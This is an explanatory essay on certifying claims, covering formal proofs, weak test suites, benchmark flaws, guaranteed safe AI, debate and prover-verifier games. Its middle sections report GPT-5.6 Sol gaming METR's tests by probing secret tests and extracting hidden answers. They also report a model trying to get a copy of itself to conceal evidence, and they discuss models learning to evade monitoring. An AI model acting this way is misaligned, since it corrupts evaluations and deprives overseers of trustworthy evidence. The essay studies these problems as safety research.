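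A reader can start checking a manuscript that has a Lean proof by reading the formal statement, though the written argument may differ from the formal one, as it does for Navier–Stokes. If there is no Lean proof, the reader has to check the argument or rely on the model's record, which could be misleading if it comes from the formalized results. An argument with a gap is harder to formalize than a sound one, so manuscripts without a Lean proof may contain more errors than that record suggests.

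## Claims that come with no checkable certificate

Someone could still formalize the manuscripts that OpenAI released without Lean proofs, if their theorems are true. Many other claims have no checkable certificate, and better provers would not help. Every proof of a claim may be too long to check, or there may be no way to show that a record matches the world. People may not agree on what a claim means, or the claim may be about something that hasn't happened yet.

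### What can be missing

Most strong players believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a mistake, but nobody has proved it. A certificate would consist of two strategies, one that never loses as White and one that never loses as Black, and the checker would only need to know the rules. But each strategy must include a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, there are 30^40, or about 10^59, possible sequences of 40 opponent moves. Many of these lead to the same position, but there are still about 5 × 10^44 possible positions.

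Some chess positions have short certificates. For example, a position with only the two kings is a draw because neither king can ever checkmate the other. Computers have worked out the result of every position with at most seven pieces, but the tables fill more than 16 terabytes. An interactive proof could in principle replace such a table with an exchange of questions and answers, but nobody could build a generator powerful enough for the whole game. For the starting position, people have to rely on players' opinions and programs' evaluations.

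A program can recalculate every average in a drug trial's small spreadsheet, which confirms that the averages follow from the numbers but not that the patients existed. John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined 526 trials submitted to it between 2017 and 2020. He judged that false data appeared in 2 percent of the trials for which he had only summary tables, compared with 44 percent of those for which he had a row of data for each patient. The groups are not strictly comparable, because the journal asked for the full data more often when it expected problems. Still, he caught many forgers through signs such as copied blocks of numbers, which a more careful forger would have avoided. A digital signature from the laboratory's equipment would make later changes detectable, but one would still have to trust whoever loaded the blood samples.

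People have no agreed specification for a good essay. A program can count the words and look for spelling mistakes, and a teacher can add a rubric that requires a thesis and three pieces of evidence, but a dull essay can still meet the rubric. Wise advice is even harder to specify, because what counts as wise depends on what the recipient wants.

A forecast that it will rain tomorrow is easy to check once tomorrow has passed. "There is a 70 percent chance of rain" is harder to check, because neither a wet day nor a dry one proves it wrong. If a forecaster says "70 percent" on 100 days, the forecasts are right, and the days are independent, it will rain on 61 to 79 of them with about 95 percent probability. A forecaster who should have said 65 percent would usually fall in that range too. A long record can expose large errors, but it is evidence about the forecaster, and applying it to the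 next forecast requires assuming that forecast will be like the earlier ones.

### Tests as weak checkers

Programmers usually check software with tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A test suite is a checker in the sense used so far, but it is not sound. For example, a sorting program that stores the answers to its 20 tests and returns an empty list for any other input passes all 20.

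Random tests are better, though they still establish less than a proof. A program that fails on 1 percent of inputs passes 300 independent random tests with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. Passing all 300 is therefore good evidence that the program fails on less than 1 percent of similar inputs. It is almost no evidence against a fault that only one input out of 2^64 triggers, and an attacker may need only that input.

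Test suites also reject correct programs, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems that AI companies used widely. Each problem gives a model a real bug report from an open-source Python project and the code from before the repair. The model changes the code without seeing the tests. Some of the tests fail on the old code and should now pass, while others passed before and should still pass.

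OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. In at least 59.4 percent of the 138, they found flaws in the tests or the description that made the problem extremely difficult or impossible:

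| Flaw | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require one particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions |
| Tests check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original repair fixed three bugs and the tests check all three, but the description covers one |
| Other | 5.1% | |

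The 59.4 percent is a share of the problems that were hard for o3, not of the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16 percent of the 500. If no honest solution could pass any of these 82, the highest honest score would be about 84 percent. The best reported score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in the previous six months, so there was little room left to measure further progress. Three experts had reviewed each problem before OpenAI published the set in 2024, and the flaws that remained suggest how hard it is to write tests that accept every correct program and no others.

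Some models passed these flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the description, for at least some tasks.

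Someone who only needs that bug fixed doesn't need to know whether the model remembered the repair or worked it out. But the difference matters a lot when people use a benchmark to predict how well a model will repair bugs it has never seen. The code is the same in either case, so they can only tell which happened from information about how the model produced it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. It later audited SWE-bench Pro too and found serious flaws in about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks, according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*.

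### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026 the research group METR (2026) tried to measure the abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that Trail of Bits and Patrick Hulin used to find faults in Lean. METR usually measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half of the time. To estimate it, METR gives the model over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). The length of a task is the time a person would need, not the time the model runs (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026).

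GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

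| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Counting the cheating attempts as failures may be too harsh, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it without cheating. Counting them as successes is too generous. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the range in the second row is so wide.

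Because it had no reliable score, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark results supplied by OpenAI, and concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of cheating is not a fixed property of the model.

### Why the process matters again

A passed test is evidence, like a witness's report, and its value depends on how often wrong programs also pass. With a test suite, that rate can be anything, and it depends on the model that wrote the program. As an invented example, suppose two models each write a correct program half of the time, and correct programs pass the tests 90 percent of the time. If the first model has never seen the tests, perhaps 10 percent of its wrong programs pass by luck, so a program that passes is 90 percent likely to be correct.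 If the second model can read the tests and makes every wrong program pass, a program that passes is only about 47 percent likely to be correct. The second model's pass looks the same to the user as the first's, but it is not useful evidence that the program is correct.

To know which calculation applies, someone has to look at how the model worked. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning, which OpenAI avoids training on so that models have less incentive to hide their intentions. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it says a test before release can't rule this out. OpenAI's records already included a case in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A transcript of the model's reasoning is therefore useful evidence of how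 the model worked, but not a certificate.

### A certificate for how an AI system behaves

Because of these problems, some researchers want proofs to replace tests of AI systems. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, argue that even a hostile system can't prove a falsehood, so people can check its proofs "independent of the alignment status" of the system that wrote them. They extend the idea of proof-carrying code to powerful AI. An AI system would discover a useful method, write it as an ordinary program, and prove that the program meets a specification people wrote with AI help. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished program usually won't be a neural network, because a large network's inner workings are too messy to verify.

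They also want hardware to enforce the check. A graphics processor would not run a program without a valid proof, and a DNA synthesis machine would not make a sequence without one. In their example, a terrorist group uses AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones, and the lack of valid proofs would block the plan at each stage. They consider this the only way to guarantee control of AI systems more capable than people.

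Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a more general design with three parts. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces or checks evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The strongest kind of evidence is a proof. The guarantee can also be a limit on probability. For a set of world models, one might require that

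for every model M in the set, P_M(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small number that people have chosen in advance.

A water heater makes a simple example. The specification is that the temperature must never exceed 90 degrees. According to the world model, in one minute the water warms by 0 to 3 degrees if the heater is on, and cools by 0 to 2 degrees if it is off. An AI system proposes a controller that turns the heater on only when the water is at 85 degrees or below. As a certificate, it supplies the claim that the temperature never exceeds 88 degrees, which the verifier checks in three steps:

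1. The water starts at 88 degrees or below.
2. If the heater is on, the water was at 85 degrees or below, so a minute later it is at 88 or below.
3. If the heater is off, the water doesn't get warmer, so it stays at 88 or below.

Nobody has to know how the controller was found, provided that the world model is right. It could come from any amount of search by any system, however untrustworthy.

### The proof is only as good as the world model

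If the heater's switch sticks on, the water will boil. The proof remains valid because the world model doesn't include faulty switches. All certificates for behaviour in the physical world have this weakness, and critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that anyone can write an adequate model for the dangers that matter most.

Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless, for instance, would require a model of its effects on the human body and knowledge of the body's initial state. In 2022 a leading simulation of a single, unusually simple cell covered only 20 minutes of its life, and a human body has tens of trillions of cells. A correct proof about a synthesis machine would also not show that the physical machine matches its description. Engineers used formal methods on the computer system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved properties of the design, not that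 the rover would land safely.

Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on a British research programme in this area, replied to critics that the proposal does not depend on a failure rate of zero, since the specification can allow a small probability of harm. This makes the promise more modest, but that probability also comes from the world model.

Nora Ammann, who directs the same programme, answers in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more. The heater's model sets only an upper limit of 3 degrees on how much the water will warm. The model can also allow for a thermometer error of 1 degree. The controller still works, because the water could really be at 86 degrees when the heater comes on and would reach at most 89.

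The less we know, the more this caution restricts the controller. If the thermometer may be wrong by 10 degrees, the controller has to turn the heater off whenever the reading is above 77. If we know even less, the only provably safe controller leaves the heater off. For a chatbot, the model would have to allow for every way a person might react to a sentence. A commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone could produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology.

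In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that he likes formal verification but that many papers claim too much for it. In a comment on Ammann's post, he called guaranteed safe AI "vaporware" and said that it suits closed, well-understood settings, whereas its supporters justify it by the dangers of AI in general. Another commenter thought this unfair to a proposal less than a year old.

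Omohundro explained in another comment that a biosafety board would draw up a list of permitted sequences, and a gatekeeper between the AI system and the machine would check each request against it. He had never proposed a program that decides which DNA is safe. The list replaces a claim that nobody can prove, that a sequence is safe, with one that is easy to check, that the sequence is on the list. The board's judgment still has no certificate, and useful sequences that it hasn't considered stay forbidden. One also needs to show that nobody can bypass the gatekeeper, which depends on a model of the device and of possible attacks on it, though engineers know far more about locks and circuits than about the effects of an unknown virus.

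Supporters also propose to monitor the world model while the system runs. If the water warms by 5 degrees in a minute, the model is wrong, and a backup can cut the power. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks a real guarantee would make it pointless. That seems too strong, because the guarantee holds only if the model is right, and monitoring tests the model. Monitoring can still catch an error too late if the first departure from the model is also the disaster. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI agents learn world models in a form that a verifier can analyse, and update them as they go. Researchers can measure the error of such models only in situations they have data for, so the error elsewhere remains unknown.

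### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could control systems such as power grids with mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would help build consensus that powerful AI should act on the world only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI models for this work. It moved £18 million from that plan to tools for writing and checking formal models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. He also argues that training on proofs is safer than training on tests, because a proof has to cover every case and so is much harder to "reward hack",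 or pass without doing the task.

The programme then dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity its first priority. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists eight projects, sharing £22 million, that aim to prove the security of widely used software and hardware. Some aim to contain AI agents and others to protect code on millions of Android phones. Dalrymple became an adviser and Ammann took over as director. The existing projects on physical systems, including one on medicine supply chains, will run to their planned end.

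Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected and a lower chance of an early international agreement on gatekeepers. It doesn't cite the objection about world models, but the new focus avoids the most serious part of it, because a computer program comes much closer to being its own exact description than a human body does. There is also some evidence that the method works for software. An earlier American programme put the seL4 kernel and other verified components into real machines, including a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by security experts.

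The plan also acknowledges that as AI systems take over the proofs, what people have to trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". For a power grid, someone must decide how much blackout risk is acceptable, and the people affected may disagree. A proof can't settle such questions fairly, and ARIA is paying for research on how to do so. The programme ends in 2027.

### Debate

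When nobody can write a specification, people may still be able to recognize a mistake that someone points out. *AI safety via debate* (Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, 2018) proposes using this ability by having two AI systems give opposing answers to a question and then criticize each other's arguments, while a person decides who won. Suppose one debater claims that a 500-page contract contains no penalty for late payment. If there is a penalty clause on page 312, the other debater can quote it, and the judge has to read only that page.

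For harder questions, each debater attacks the weakest point in the other's last reply, until the dispute is about something the judge can settle directly. Similarly, a chess spectator sees only one of a vast number of possible lines of play, but strong players will have chosen the moves that matter. Irving and colleagues showed that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to polynomial time could decide any question in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognize a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. It was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9 percent when two debaters chose them.

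In the original theory, the honest debater may need more computation than any real debater could do to defend the truth. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras removed this requirement in 2023 for questions that a feasible computation can answer with access to human judgments. In their protocols, the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with far more, and the person makes only a few of the judgments.

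In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano found another difficulty when they ran debates between people. A dishonest debater can present a long argument that contains a mistake, without knowing where it is. The honest debater can't find it either, so the judge sees many plausible steps and no good objection. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) deals with this by changing the second debater's task. One system, the prover, splits its claim into smaller ones, and the other, the estimator, gives a probability for each. The prover then has to challenge one of these probabilities, and the debate continues on that smaller claim.

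The estimator can now assign a claim a lower probability without finding the mistake. If an argument has a thousand independent steps, the chance that all of them are right is only 37 percent when each is 99.9 percent likely to be right, but 90 percent when each is 99.99 percent likely. No estimator can reliably tell 99.9 percent from 99.99 percent, so the protocol works only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on differences this small. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this a stability assumption. It rules out long arguments in which everything depends on every step, including most mathematical proofs.

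*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that for any question that debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. Like the PCP theorem, this result assumes a carefully constructed record, not an ordinary conversation.

Experiments on debate have had mixed results. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had language models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped AI judges in similar tasks, but on mathematics and logic, where the judge had all the information, it was not consistently better than letting the judge answer alone. Both studies used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score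 the judges. People would most want a debate on questions whose answers they can't check, and those are the questions on which it is hardest to test whether the more persuasive debater is also the more truthful one.

### Prover–verifier games

A prover–verifier game trains a model to give answers that a weaker model can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024 with school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded a larger model for solutions that the verifier rated highly. These solutions had to be correct when the larger model played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. The researchers then trained the verifier on both kinds of solution and repeated the cycle.

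Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with little time judged the helpful solutions more accurately, but the sneaky ones misled them more. When Kirchner and colleagues trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. Training for clarity improved accuracy only about half as much.

A learned verifier is still a weak checker. It was trained against one sneaky model, and another model may fool it in new ways. The training also needs problems with known answers, so using the verifier on other problems means assuming that what it learned carries over. Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by training a model against a fixed verifier they have proved sound. Their model calculates greatest common divisors and certifies each one as Euclid's extended algorithm does. But this method requires a sound verifier, and none exists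 for essays or advice.

### Splitting a medical recommendation

One can also divide a claim into parts that a checker can confirm and parts that someone has to judge. Suppose an AI system recommends the blood thinner apixaban to an 82-year-old woman. She has an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, can't take the older drug warfarin, and takes aspirin. The recommendation combines a dose, some evidence and a judgment about risks.

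The dose follows a published rule. Patients normally take 5 milligrams twice a day, but only 2.5 if at least two of three conditions hold: they are 80 or older, they weigh 60 kilograms or less, or their blood creatinine, a sign of how well the kidneys work, is at least 1.5 milligrams per decilitre. The woman weighs 58 kilograms and her creatinine is 1.1. She meets the age and weight conditions, so her dose is 2.5 milligrams. A short program can check this, but only against the record. If a nurse weighed her in pounds and entered 128 without the unit, the program will count only one condition and approve twice the right dose.

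For evidence, the system cites AVERROES, a trial published in 2011 that compared apixaban with aspirin in 5,599 such patients. A program can compare the quoted figures with the paper and do the subtraction:

| Event | Apixaban, per 1,000 patients a year | Aspirin, per 1,000 patients a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body | 16 | 37 | 21 fewer |
| Major bleeding | 14 | 12 | 2 more |

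This check catches invented citations and misquoted numbers, which are common faults in text written by language models. It can't confirm that the trial took place as described, or that its averages apply to this woman, who is older than most of the patients. The organizers also stopped the trial early because apixaban was doing so well, and trials stopped for that reason tend to exaggerate the benefit.

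The last step is to weigh the risks. Let w be how bad a major bleed is for her compared with a stroke, so that w = 1 means equally bad. On the trial's figures, apixaban is better if 21 is greater than 2w, which holds unless she considers a bleed at least 10.5 times as bad as a stroke, and few people would. But if she has had a stomach ulcer, a doctor might expect 20 extra bleeds instead of 2, and the drug is then better only if w is below about 1.05. The program can check the inequality for any numbers she and her doctor give it, but it can't determine what those numbers should be.

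Splitting the recommendation also adds the claim that nothing important is missing, and that claim has no certificate. Every check above would still pass if the woman were taking another medicine that interacts badly with apixaban. Verified software can have the same kind of gap in its specification. A longer checklist or a second system that looks for objections can make such a gap less likely, but her doctor still has to ask what else she takes.
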